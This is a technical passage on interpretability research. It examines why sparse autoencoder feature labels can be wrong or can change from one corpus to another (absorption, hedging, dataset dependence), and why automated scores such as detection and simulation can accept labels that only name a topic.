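A sparsity penalty can also keep a feature inactive where, according to its label, it should be active. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. It occurs when one concept implies another, as being the word "short" implies starting with S. An SAE with a separate feature for each concept would have to activate both on "short". It can use one fewer activation if the "short" feature includes the "starts with S" direction and the "starts with S" feature stays off for that word.

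Chanin and colleagues' main example comes from an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One feature is active on most words that start with S, but not on "short", where a feature for that word is active instead. When the model had to give the first letter of "short", ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. Removing the "starts with S" direction from that feature eliminated almost all of this effect. In artificial data, an SAE recovered independent features perfectly, but absorption appeared when one feature could be active only together with another. The team also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

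Absorption makes two labels wrong. "Starts with S" is too broad because it omits the exception, and "short" is too narrow because that feature also encodes the first letter. The strongest examples of either feature can't reveal these errors. Topics also form hierarchies, so a "medicine" feature could fail to activate on passages about vaccines because a vaccine feature has absorbed the medical direction. Such a passage would look like a same-topic negative and count against the label "medicine", even though the feature does encode the topic outside the vaccine passages.

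*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) uses the term "feature hedging" for what happens when an SAE has too few features to represent two correlated concepts separately. The SAE represents one of them and mixes in some of the other, because this lowers the average reconstruction error. The term is unrelated to hedged claims in text, but an SAE with a feature for hedged claims and none for medicine would be in this position in the example corpus. Since 68% of hedged passages there are medical, adding roughly two-thirds of the medical direction to every hedged passage would give the smallest average squared error.

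Chanin and colleagues found that the mixing affects both the direction that activates a feature and the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. A hedged claim would therefore activate the feature more strongly in medical text, and a boost of this kind made the ten strongest examples in the previous section all medical. Even if the model represents hedging and medicine entirely separately, SAE training can thus lead to the label "medical text", which would be wrong because medicine is the smaller part of the mixture.

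A strong sparsity penalty can prevent feature hedging when concepts are merely correlated. This seems to contradict Till, but a feature that mixed hedges with medical text would also activate on medical text without hedges, and the penalty discourages those extra activations. In the experiments, a weak penalty led to mixing and one a hundred times stronger did not. The penalty made no difference when one concept implied the other, or when the two tended not to occur together. In the latter case, the SAE subtracted some of the second concept. A feature for hedged claims might then be less active in recipes, where hedges are rare, and recipes would be missing from its strongest examples.

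Real SAEs show feature hedging too. Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, continued training, and measured how far the old features shifted along the new directions. The shift was much larger in small dictionaries than in large ones, but still above chance with 65,536 features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) links the same kind of mixing to setting the wrong limit on how many features may be active at once. In its artificial data too, positive correlations added a component of the other feature, negative correlations subtracted one, and uncorrelated features were not mixed.

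### Features that are active together

Correlated features do not always merge. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for SAE features in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B that are often active on the same token. For each pair, they divided the number of tokens on which both were active by the number on which at least one was. They then removed the links between pairs with low ratios, leaving clusters of closely connected features.

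One cluster of features in Gemma-2-2B is active on the word "of" after an expression of quantity. One feature is active in every case, while others respond to "one of", "some of" or "all of". The "some of" feature is stronger than the "all of" feature for "many of", and weaker for "almost all of". Together, the features therefore express a scale that a label for any one of them would not describe. Clarke and colleagues could still interpret most features individually, and wider SAEs had fewer and smaller clusters.

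Researchers can find connections between features that come from the corpus by looking for features that are active in the same documents. Jiang, Sun and colleagues did this with 5,000 texts from the Pile in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Features for questions and answers often appeared with features for software, because the Pile draws heavily on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where software is a common subject. Biographical features appeared with features for category lists, which Wikipedia places at the end of its articles. These features were still separate in the sparse autoencoder (SAE) they used, which was trained on chat conversations. An SAE trained on the Pile would have been more likely to merge them.

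### Different training text, different features

If correlations in the training text shape the features, then SAEs trained on different corpora should learn different features from the same model. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compares such SAEs on GPT-2 Small, using dictionaries of 12,288 features. It counts a feature as matched if the other SAE has one that points in nearly the same direction.

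| Difference between the two SAEs | Matched features |
|---|---|
| Random starting values only | 55% |
| The Pile and RedPajama | 29% |
| OpenWebText and RedPajama | 24% |
| OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15% |
| The Pile and TinyStories | 11% |
| RedPajama and TinyStories | 6% |

TinyStories is a collection of artificial short stories, and the other three consist largely or entirely of web text. The choice of corpus clearly mattered more than the random start, though this result comes from one small model. Several features could also match the same counterpart, which makes all the percentages somewhat too high.

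The 55% baseline shows that part of the difference between corpora is chance. Chance can matter even more in larger SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs for Llama 3 8B that had about 131,000 features each and differed only in their random start. Only 30% of the features were shared. The corpus can also affect this instability. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) found that pairs of SAEs trained on Pythia 2.8B with different random starts shared 29% of their features when the training text came from the model itself, but 13% when it came from the instruction collection FLAN. Web text did not have this disadvantage in the other models they tested.

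The amount of text matters too. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained on small samples of a web corpus with one trained on 500 million tokens. When an SAE was trained on 5 million tokens, 2% of its features had a close counterpart in the larger run. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Features that matched less closely could have unrelated labels. In one pair of features that were each other's best match, one was labeled "words related to medical topics" and the other, roughly, "mathematical expressions and code". The features in a closely aligned pair had nearly the same label, both describing comparative adjectives and adverbs.

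In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for two Gemma-2 models on 195,000 medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15 to 20 percentage points more of the variance in the activations than public SAEs of the same size trained on broad text. Their features were also more specific, with labels such as "taste sensations" and "infectious mononucleosis". When all the training text is medical, a general medicine feature does little to distinguish one passage from another, so training favors features that represent distinctions within medicine.

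*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* describes a case where broad text seems to have produced the more topical feature. The experimenters trained two SAEs on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one with the Pile and one with chat conversations. They then compared each SAE's features with the "refusal direction", which separates harmful requests, which the model tends to refuse, from harmless ones. The closest feature in the chat-trained SAE was active mainly at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The closest feature in the Pile-trained SAE often responded to words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", and the experimenters interpreted it as a general "referring to harm" feature. It took more than 32 features from the Pile-trained SAE to approximate the refusal direction better than one feature from the chat-trained SAE. The experimenters attribute the difference to the Pile containing plenty of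 text about harm but few harmful instructions, which would have made a separate feature for such instructions a poor use of the dictionary. The comparison covers one small model, with one SAE per corpus and only a quick reading of the examples.

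## Does a feature get the same name from a different corpus?

Training an SAE on different text changes its features, but a researcher can also keep one feature and look for its strongest examples in a different corpus. For the hedging feature described earlier, the top ten examples from a collection of court opinions would be hedged passages about law, and the labeler might write "legal reasoning" instead of "medical text". This disagreement would show that at least one of the labels describes the corpus rather than the feature.

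In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found conflicts between labels from different corpora in BERT, a 2018 language model that turns sentences into vectors instead of continuing them. In 2026, van der Ben and colleagues compared labels and scores for SAE features across four corpora.

### One neuron, three subjects

Bolukbasi and colleagues used 164,246 questions from the website Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia sentences from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 entries from a random part of Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. To summarize each sentence, they took BERT's final-layer vector for the marker it puts at the start of every text. They treated each of the vector's 768 numbers as a neuron and looked at the ten sentences from each collection that activated it most.

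On Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In the question-answering dataset, they began with a date, such as the day in 1940 when a British pilot rammed a German bomber. In the novels, characters took a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Someone who saw only one of these collections would have had no reason to doubt the label it suggested.

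To find out how common such patterns were, two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing how it had been chosen. Some sets contained the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, others contained those that scored highest along a random direction in BERT's activation space, and the rest contained random sentences.

| Type of set | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
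|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The strongest examples for random directions looked as meaningful as those for neurons. A random direction mixes all 768 neurons in arbitrary proportions, so there is no reason to expect BERT to use it for anything in particular. A clear pattern in ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents one concept.

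The patterns also changed with the collection, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. This average is less reliable than the 80% figure because the 25 neuron sets include only five to eight from each collection. One set can also contain several patterns, and the annotators differed in how readily they identified them. One annotator recorded 40 patterns for 25 directions, while another recorded 23 patterns for 40 directions. A useful baseline would be the number of patterns found across several samples from the same collection.

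The result also implies less about SAE features because it comes from sentence vectors. People who label SAE features often see which token caused the activation, but the annotators in the BERT study saw only whole sentences, where the topic is easy to notice. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at two earlier layers and believe the same thing happens there, but they left token-level vectors to future work.

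### Why the patterns changed

One reason is that the four collections occupy different parts of BERT's activation space. A simple linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's collection from its vector, so the sentences furthest along a direction also came from different parts of the space in each collection. Another reason is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The sentences furthest along any direction may therefore be close neighbors, and so resemble each other, even if the direction has no meaning.

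Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept such as mathematics:

- A global concept has a direction along which mathematical sentences become more common, wherever one starts.
- A dataset-level concept has such a direction only in the region that one collection occupies.
- A local concept is a cluster of mathematical sentences, with no direction that leads to more and more of them.

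The label "mathematics" would be valid for a global concept, but for a dataset-level concept it would be valid only within that dataset. For a local concept, it would only describe the cluster that happened to lie furthest out.

To test whether clusters cause the patterns, they computed a locality score for each direction. They measured how similar its ten strongest sentences were to one another, and how similar each was to its ten nearest neighbors in the full space. They then compared the two histograms, $h_1$ and $h_2$:

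$$L(h_1,h_2)=\frac{\sum_i \min\big(h_1(i),h_2(i)\big)}{\sum_i \max\big(h_1(i),h_2(i)\big)}$$

The score is 1 if the histograms are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. It averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without, a difference that chance would rarely produce ($p=0.0004$). Clusters therefore seem to contribute to the patterns. But both averages are close to zero, and the difference was not significant at the 5% level in either Wikipedia collection, so the evidence doesn't support the conclusion that the patterns come primarily from clusters.

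Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked for directions with a stable meaning by counting words. For each neuron, they sorted a collection's sentences by activation, divided them into five equal groups, and checked whether a given token's frequency rose or fell steadily from the first group to the last. Five numbers in random order would rise or fall steadily 1.7% of the time (2 of 120 possible orders). They tested 915 tokens that were common enough in all four collections.

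In any one collection, 23% to 30% of the neuron-token pairs passed. Only 7% to 11% passed in both of any two collections, 3% to 4% in all of any three, and 1.9% in all four. That 1.9% is about 13,000 pairs, far more than expected by chance, so some directions keep part of their meaning across collections. But only about one in fourteen of the pairs that passed in the novels also passed in the other three collections.

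Results agreed more between similar collections. In the two Wikipedia collections, 10.7% of pairs changed steadily in the same direction, compared with about 3.4% expected if the results were unrelated. For the novels and the question-answering dataset, 5.9% did, compared with an expected 3.1%. The tokens that passed the test most often in all four collections included "can", "is", "are" and "if". This fits Church's finding that words with little content cluster less by subject, but common words also have steadier counts, which makes the test easier to pass.

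Unusual sentences were another possible cause of the conflicting patterns. On Quora, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top tens. A question about the word "lolos" in a Dr. Dre song was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But leaving out the most distant 1%, or even 10%, did not eliminate the conflicting patterns.

### Objections to the BERT result

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) attributes the conflicts to subtle polysemanticity, where a neuron responds to several unrelated things. On this view, neuron 221 may respond to song questions, dates and characters taking things out of pockets, and each collection shows one part of its behavior. Each label would be incomplete, and an SAE that separated the parts should give features with more stable names.

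Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that two choices may protect their work from the problem. They study neurons whose output weights match a particular token, such as "go", so they can tell what a neuron promotes without reading any examples. They also take examples from the Pile, which combines many sources, including code, books and academic writing. Of 50 sets of strongest prompts, none came from a single source, and 37 came from three to five sources.

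Using varied sources helps, but different sources can cover the same subject. The Pile, for instance, has two collections of biomedical papers. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that the problem could remain for a neuron that activates most strongly in only one kind of text.

Image models have a similar problem. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) compares explanations based on two collections of labeled images, ADE20k and Pascal. When a model recognized a cornfield, the Pascal explanation included "dog" as an important concept, but the ADE20k explanation did not. All three explanation methods gave very different results for the two collections, so the study concludes that an explanation applies only to images like those used to produce it.

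### Four labels for an SAE feature

van der Ben and colleagues studied SAE features of Pythia-160M and of Apertus-8B, a larger multilingual model from Switzerland. They took 10,000 passages of 32 tokens from each of four corpora: the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia, and code from GitHub. For each corpus, Gemini Flash read up to ten of a feature's strongest passages and wrote a label.

Feature 4081 of Apertus received a different label on each of four corpora, with no obvious connection between them. On the Pile, the label was about titles, headings and introductory sentences. On C4 it was about the ends of phrases, on Wikipedia about passive constructions with "by", and on GitHub about assembly language.

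Changing the corpus can also reveal a better label. For feature 7223 of Pythia, the labels from the Pile, C4 and Wikipedia were about bacteria, diseases and infections, but the label from GitHub was about computer viruses. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that the feature represents a broader concept of viruses or infection, which would be hard to guess from the Pile alone.

The GitHub labels also suggest that some names describe the corpus more than the feature. Of the four features that van der Ben and colleagues describe in detail, three have a GitHub label about assembly language, although their other labels have little in common. Assembly code in GitHub, like the odd song questions in Quora, may be an unusual kind of text that activates many features. Four hand-picked examples can't establish this, but it would be easy to check by counting how often each passage appears among the strongest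 examples of different features.

Some features got no name from some corpora because they were inactive in those samples. Of the 258 Pythia features active on the Pile sample, 190 were active in all four. Many others were active on fewer than ten passages, so the labeler had few examples to work from.

### Measuring agreement

van der Ben and colleagues did not grade the labels' agreement by hand. They scored every label on text from its own corpus in four ways. Simulation compares predicted activations with actual ones, detection and fuzzing test whether a scorer can recognize active passages or tokens, and purity measures whether the strongest passages fit the label.

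They then used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) to measure how well each feature kept its score:

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to lasting differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's scores when the corpus changes. If these are 0.03 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.75. An ICC near 1 means that each feature scores about the same on every corpus, and one near 0 means that a feature's score on one corpus is almost no help in predicting its score on another. Estimates can fall slightly below zero. Van der Ben and colleagues call values under 0.5 poor.

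For comparison, they also kept the Pile as the corpus and changed only the examples. They drew ten passages at random from the 100 that activated a feature most, and repeated this five times.

| Score | Model | ICC for a new corpus | ICC for a fresh draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Pythia | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Simulation | Apertus | 0.16 | −0.05 |
| Detection | Pythia | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Detection | Apertus | 0.41 | 0.07 |
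| Fuzzing | Pythia | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Fuzzing | Apertus | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Purity | Pythia | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Purity | Apertus | 0.11 | −0.08 |

All the values are poor, and the fresh draw has the lower ICC in five of the eight rows. Simulation scores were much more stable when a language model only reworded the labels, with an ICC of 0.86 for Pythia and 0.93 for Apertus.

### New corpus or new examples?

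Drawing other examples from the same corpus changes the scores as much as switching to a new corpus does. This doesn't show that the corpus hardly matters, because each corpus was a single sample of 10,000 passages, so switching corpora also changed the sample. The values for a new corpus therefore combine differences in subject with ordinary sampling noise.

The draws also differed systematically from the corpus runs, which used the ten strongest passages for each feature, while the draws sampled from the top 100. On the Pile, the average simulation score for Pythia was 0.71 in the corpus run, but between −0.12 and 0.52 in the five draws. Only 143 Pythia features had at least ten activating passages in the Pile sample, so for many features the pool must have either held fewer than 100 passages or included some that didn't activate the feature.

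The five draws also don't look fully random. Their average simulation scores were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 for Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 for Apertus. Each average covers more than 150 features, so random differences should mostly cancel out and the draws should not fall in the same order for both models, but they do. A shared random seed may have picked the same positions from every feature's ranking.

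These shifts lower the ICC because they count as changes in each feature's score even when all features shift together. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that without the shifts, the ICC for simulation would be about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus. Both values are still very low, so the shifts only partly explain the low ICC.

The two ICC columns also use slightly different formulas. If both used the new-corpus formula, the simulation value for a fresh draw on Pythia would be about 0.07, above the 0.03 for a new corpus rather than below it. The ranking of the two effects is therefore less certain than it appears in the table.

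The estimated shares of variance also depend on the score. For detection on Pythia, the corpus accounts for 60% and the draw for 20%. For simulation, the draw accounts for 50% and the corpus for 38%. The 50% comes from the detailed results of van der Ben and colleagues, whose main text gives the 59% mentioned earlier.

A cleaner experiment would take several independent samples from each corpus and always label a feature from the ten passages in the sample that activate it most strongly. If labels from two Pile samples differed as much as labels from the Pile and Wikipedia, sampling noise could explain the difference between the corpora. Any difference beyond that would be due to their content.

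### Is the feature specific to one kind of text?

Even a real difference between the labels from two corpora wouldn't prove that a particular label is wrong. A feature for closing brackets in code may activate only weakly on Wikipedia, and a label based on those activations could be misleading even if the label from GitHub is accurate. But van der Ben and colleagues argue that such specialization can't explain the disagreement between the Pile and C4, since both are general web text.

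A measure called lift supports the argument. Lift is the overlap between the lists of the ten best-scoring features in two corpora, divided by the overlap expected by chance, so a lift of 1 means the overlap is at chance level. For simulation, the reported lift between the Pile and C4 is 0.68 in both models.

This comparison has several problems. In the full results, 0.68 is the Pythia value for the whole corpus experiment, not for this pair, and the corresponding value for Apertus is 0.97. The lists are also very short. With 190 features, two random lists of ten share about half a feature on average, so one match more or less changes the lift greatly. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.68 runs from 0 to 2.63.

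The Pile is also more varied than C4, with code, books and academic papers, so a feature for code or scientific prose could have much stronger examples in the Pile. Comparing two samples of C4 would test the argument better than comparing the Pile with C4.

In a related comparison, Paulo and colleagues tested one SAE for Gemma 2 9B with examples from either the Pile or the web collection RedPajama-v2. Many features were less active on RedPajama, but the median detection score was similar, at 0.74 against 0.76 on the Pile. This agrees with the stable averages that van der Ben and colleagues found, and it has the same limitation. A median can stay the same while some features' scores rise and others fall, and two conflicting labels can each score well on their own corpus.

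### Similar labels, different scores

The ICC is computed from scores, so a low value doesn't prove that the labels changed. In all five draws, feature 2208 of Pythia received nearly the same label, about algebraic equations and variables. Its simulation score still ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Since the labels barely changed, the variation in simulation score must come mainly from the passages used to test them.

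Feature 63699 of Apertus, by contrast, had labels about headings, physical properties, attributed statements and assembly language, yet its simulation scores stayed between 0.68 and 0.82, so a researcher who saw only the scores would have missed the disagreement.

Van der Ben and colleagues compared the labels directly by turning each into a vector and computing the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction.

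| What changed | Pythia | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Wording only | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Draw of examples | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Labeler | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Corpus | 0.84 | 0.82 |

This is the most direct evidence on whether a feature keeps its name. In both models, switching to a new corpus changed the labels more than drawing new examples from the same corpus did, even though it often changed the scores less. Shared examples may explain some of the difference. Two draws of ten from the same 100 passages have one passage in common on average, and more if the pool is smaller, while draws from different corpora would normally have none.

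van der Ben and colleagues describe all these similarities as high and conclude that similar labels can hide unstable scores. Feature 2208 shows that they can, but the averages don't show that labels from different corpora usually agree. The four unrelated labels of feature 4081 have an average similarity of 0.81, almost the same as the Apertus average for a new corpus. This measure apparently gives high values even to labels with little in common. Comparing the labels of randomly paired features would show how high a similarity has to be before it means anything.

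### The stability check and its cost

van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check for researchers who want to compare SAEs by their scores. The researcher chooses one factor, such as the draw, the corpus or the labeler, and repeats the labeling and scoring with only that factor changed. The scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the lift at least 2. Reports should also name the corpus and the labeler, and state how many examples and draws were used.

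The recommended default is to repeat the draw, because this takes few resources and often reveals the most instability. It is the wrong default for topical confounding. In the hedging example, the 100 passages out of a million that activate the feature most strongly would almost certainly all be medical, so five draws from them could produce five matching labels about medicine, with stable scores. Van der Ben and colleagues themselves call passing the check a minimum condition, not a guarantee that the scores are valid.

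A method for image models has the same limitation. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) resample a collection of images 100 times and name a neuron from a fixed list each time. They keep the most frequent names until these cover at least 95 of the 100 runs, so a neuron whose name varies between runs can get several. They also prove that sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, and that rare concepts need more data under some measures.

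Resampling a collection can't add examples that it lacks. Yan and colleagues imagine a chest X-ray model with a neuron that seems to detect cloudy areas in the lungs but responds to markings used by one hospital. If the markings and the cloudy areas nearly always appear together in the collection, every resample could produce the same wrong name. X-rays from another hospital would be more useful than further resampling because they could show cloudy areas without those markings.

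Repeating the labels with other corpora takes no more calls to a language model than the five draws did. The five draws took six hours and 5,970 calls for 239 Pythia features, or about 25 calls per feature, which matches one call for the label and one for each of the four scores in every draw. The experiment with four corpora took 4.7 hours and 4,705 calls. It also required running Pythia on new text, but Pythia is small enough to run on an ordinary processor.

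A few hundred features are enough to check whether a scoring method is stable, but not to find out which labels in a whole dictionary depend on the corpus. The Pythia SAE has 16,384 features, so making 25 calls for each would take about 410,000 calls, or 17 days at the same speed of roughly 1,000 calls an hour. Using only detection would be much cheaper. Paulo and colleagues estimated in 2024 that scoring 100,000 features this way with a Llama model costs 588 dollars. Scoring labels from five corpora for that many features would therefore cost just under 3,000 dollars, plus the cost of writing the labels.

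## Why do automated scores accept labels that only name the topic?

Detection takes little compute because the scorer outputs only a yes or no for each passage. But detection would also give the wrong label "medical text" a good score for the hedging feature. Most passages that activate the feature are medical and few of the others are, so a scorer that answers yes to medical passages and no to the rest is usually right. Whether a test can catch this error depends mainly on which inactive passages it includes.

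### What the scorer sees

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced simulation scoring alongside their neuron labels in 2023, and Paulo and colleagues added scores that take less compute a year later. In all of these tests, the scorer doesn't see the feature's activations and has to predict something about them from the label.

| Score | What the scorer receives | What it does | The resulting number |
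|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The label and the tokens of a passage | Predicts the activation at each token | Correlation of predicted and actual activations |
| Detection | The label and some whole passages | Says which passages activate the feature | Balanced accuracy or AUROC |
| Fuzzing | The label and passages with some tokens marked | Says which passages have the right tokens marked | Balanced accuracy or AUROC |
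| Embedding | The label and passages, as vectors | Measures how similar each passage is to the label | AUROC |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{yes}\mid\text{active})+P(\text{no}\mid\text{inactive})\big]$$

Balanced accuracy corrects for unequal numbers of active and inactive passages. The detection test that EleutherAI described in 2024 uses fifty activating passages, five from each decile, and twenty random inactive ones. A scorer that marked every passage as active would be right 71% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

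AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is used for graded ratings. It is the probability that a random activating passage gets a higher rating than a random inactive one, with ties counting as half. If the ratings are only yes or no, AUROC equals balanced accuracy.

Researchers usually run simulation on a mixture of random passages and those that activate the feature most strongly. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the score, but it reduces noise with little computation. Simulation also tends to favor broad labels. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A scorer given the label "stop" could predict activity on every "stop" and still get a high correlation.

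### The score of a wrong label

In the example corpus, the hedging feature is active on 10,000 medical passages and 4,750 others. It is inactive on 985,250 passages, of which 40,000, or 4.1%, are medical. Suppose a scorer given the label "medical text" predicts that the feature is active on every medical passage and inactive on every other passage.

With random activating passages, 67.8% of which are medical, and random inactive ones, the balanced accuracy is

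$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.678+0.959)\approx 0.82.$$

If the activating passages are the strongest ones, 99.9% are medical, and the score rises:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.999+0.959)\approx 0.98.$$

If every passage in the test is medical, the scorer says yes to all of them. It is right about every active passage and wrong about every inactive one:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1+0)=0.50.$$

The same calculation for two other labels gives this table:

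| Activating passages | Inactive passages | "medical text" | "hedged medical claims" | "hedged claims" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 0.82 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Strongest | Random | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medical | Medical | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random | Medical | 0.34 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

When the test uses the passages that activate the feature most strongly, the label "medical text" scores 0.98 against random negatives (test passages where the feature is inactive) but 0.50 against medical negatives. The label and the activating passages are the same in both tests, so whether the score reveals the error depends only on the choice of negatives.

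Using more random negatives wouldn't help much. A test with twenty negatives contains 0.8 medical ones on average, and 44% of such tests contain none. A test with two thousand would measure the 4.1% more precisely, but the score would stay near 0.82.

The correct label scores higher in every row, but a researcher who has only one label for a feature has nothing to compare its score with. A score of 0.82 looks good on its own. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, labels for randomly chosen features of ordinary SAEs reached average AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.83 against random negatives. Those scorers made mistakes, unlike the perfect scorer in the example, but a wrong label wouldn't stand out among these scores.

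Medical passages that don't activate the feature can't reveal the error in the label "hedged medical claims", because the label correctly predicts that the feature is inactive on unhedged medical text. The label is wrong only on hedged passages about other subjects, so a test also needs activating passages from the whole range of activations. Even then, this label scores 0.84.

### Scores for marked tokens

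Fuzzing should be harder for a topical label to pass. EleutherAI made its wrong examples by marking random tokens in passages that do activate the feature, so right and wrong examples have the same mix of topics. A scorer can't tell from the label "medical text" that the mark belongs on "may" instead of "patients". Simulation should also penalize the label to some extent, because the scorer would predict high activations on medical words, while the feature actually activates on hedges.

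EleutherAI found that fuzzing "utterly fails" on the wrongly marked examples, and suspected the task was too hard for the scorer. Even a scorer that did the task well would accept the label "hedging words in medical research", since it identifies the right tokens.

Paulo and colleagues note that a label can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection if it names the right tokens but not their context. A label that names only the topic should do the opposite, so a high detection score with a low fuzzing score is a warning sign. But EleutherAI found no correlation between the two scores for labels based on random activating examples, so large gaps must also be common for other reasons, which makes this sign noisy.

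Embedding scores probably offer the least protection against labels that only name the topic. The embedding model turns the label and each passage into vectors, and a passage's vector is likely to reflect its subject more than a single cautious verb. Paulo and colleagues used a 400-million-parameter embedding model, which made this their fastest score. A 7-billion-parameter model did not improve it significantly.

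Their surprisal score probably has a similar weakness. It measures how much better a language model predicts the words of a passage when given the label than when given a fixed dummy label. Knowing that a passage is medical makes "patients", "dose" and "placebo" easier to predict, while knowing that it contains a hedge helps predict only a word or two.

### Harder negatives

EleutherAI warned in July 2024 that random counterexamples are a weak test of a label's precision, the share of passages fitting the label that activate the feature. It tried taking counterexamples from a feature's "neighbors", meaning other features with similar directions, but left the results in an appendix because the method did not fully account for features that are active together.

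*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* used similar-feature negatives on a larger scale in November 2026. Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B each labeled 100 random features from an SAE for each of eight language models, and each then tested the other's labels. A test had up to 50 activating passages and 50 random inactive ones. In a harder version, the inactive passages were ones on which a feature with a similar direction was active. For ordinary SAEs, the average AUROCs over the eight models were:

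| Labeler and scorer | Random negatives | Similar-feature negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen labels, Mistral scores | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Mistral labels, Qwen scores | 0.76 | 0.68 |

The score fell for every model, whichever model wrote the labels. On average, the labels lost 30% to 40% of their advantage over guessing.

We can't tell from these results how many of the labels were topical. A correct label could also lose points if the scorer misjudged close cases or if absorption caused exceptions. Passages that activate a similar feature also may not share a topic. If the hedging feature's closest neighbor responded to rough estimates such as "about forty", its passages could come from any subject, and "medical text" would still score well. Catching that label reliably requires negative examples on the same topic.

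Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, look for negatives that are similar to the activating sentences. By most measures of similarity, "the drug reduces pain" is close to "the drug may reduce pain", so this search should produce many negatives on the same topic. They report that existing labels tend to be too broad and that their test exposes biases in existing methods. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, similarly describe labels based on activating text as often "broad summaries of co-occurring text".

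Ma and colleagues also built labels from separate components, which helps when a feature responds to several things, and refined them over several rounds with a tree-based procedure. Both changes improved the labels.

In the hedging example, testing against close negatives would probably change the label from "medical text" to "hedged medical claims", but no further. The revised label correctly rejects "the drug reduces pain", and the other close negatives are also medical, so none of them can show that the word "medical" is unnecessary. Showing that would require a hedged sentence about another topic, which a search for similar sentences is unlikely to find.

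Ordinary text has plenty of same-topic negatives for this feature, because four out of five medical passages in the corpus contain no hedge. Other features are harder to test because the property and its usual context nearly always appear together. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to help produce counterexamples for features said to encode reasoning.

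### Starting from the label

Another approach is to generate text from the label and check whether it activates the feature. EleutherAI asked a language model to write ten passages per label and found that for many labels, the passages did not activate the feature. If the passages written for "medical text" contained hedges as often as medical text in the example corpus does, only two in ten would activate the hedging feature, making the label's failure obvious despite its detection score of 0.82.

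Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, include a test of this kind among four separate measures of how well a label fits a feature:

- **Clarity** compares activations on passages written from the label with activations on random passages from a corpus.
- **Responsiveness** compares activations on corpus passages that express the labeled concept with activations on those that don't, as judged by a language model.
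- **Purity** uses the same judged passages to measure whether the feature's strongest activations occur only where the concept is present.
- **Faithfulness** measures whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write more about the concept.

Clarity and Responsiveness use the same formula. If $a_c$ is the activation on a random passage with the concept and $a_n$ the activation on one without it, the score is

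$$G=\big|\,2P(a_c>a_n)-1\,\big|.$$

Clarity is 1 if the activations separate the two groups completely and 0 if they don't help at all. For the label "medical text", Clarity would be about 0.19, assuming generated text contains hedges as often as the corpus does and ties count as half. Purity would be high if the sample included many strong activations, since nearly all of these are medical.

Puri and colleagues show a real case with the same pattern. A feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label is just "belt". Responsiveness and Purity are high, because the passages that activate the feature do mention belts. Clarity is low, because a language model asked to write about belts produces text that doesn't activate the feature. Averaging the measures would hide this difference.

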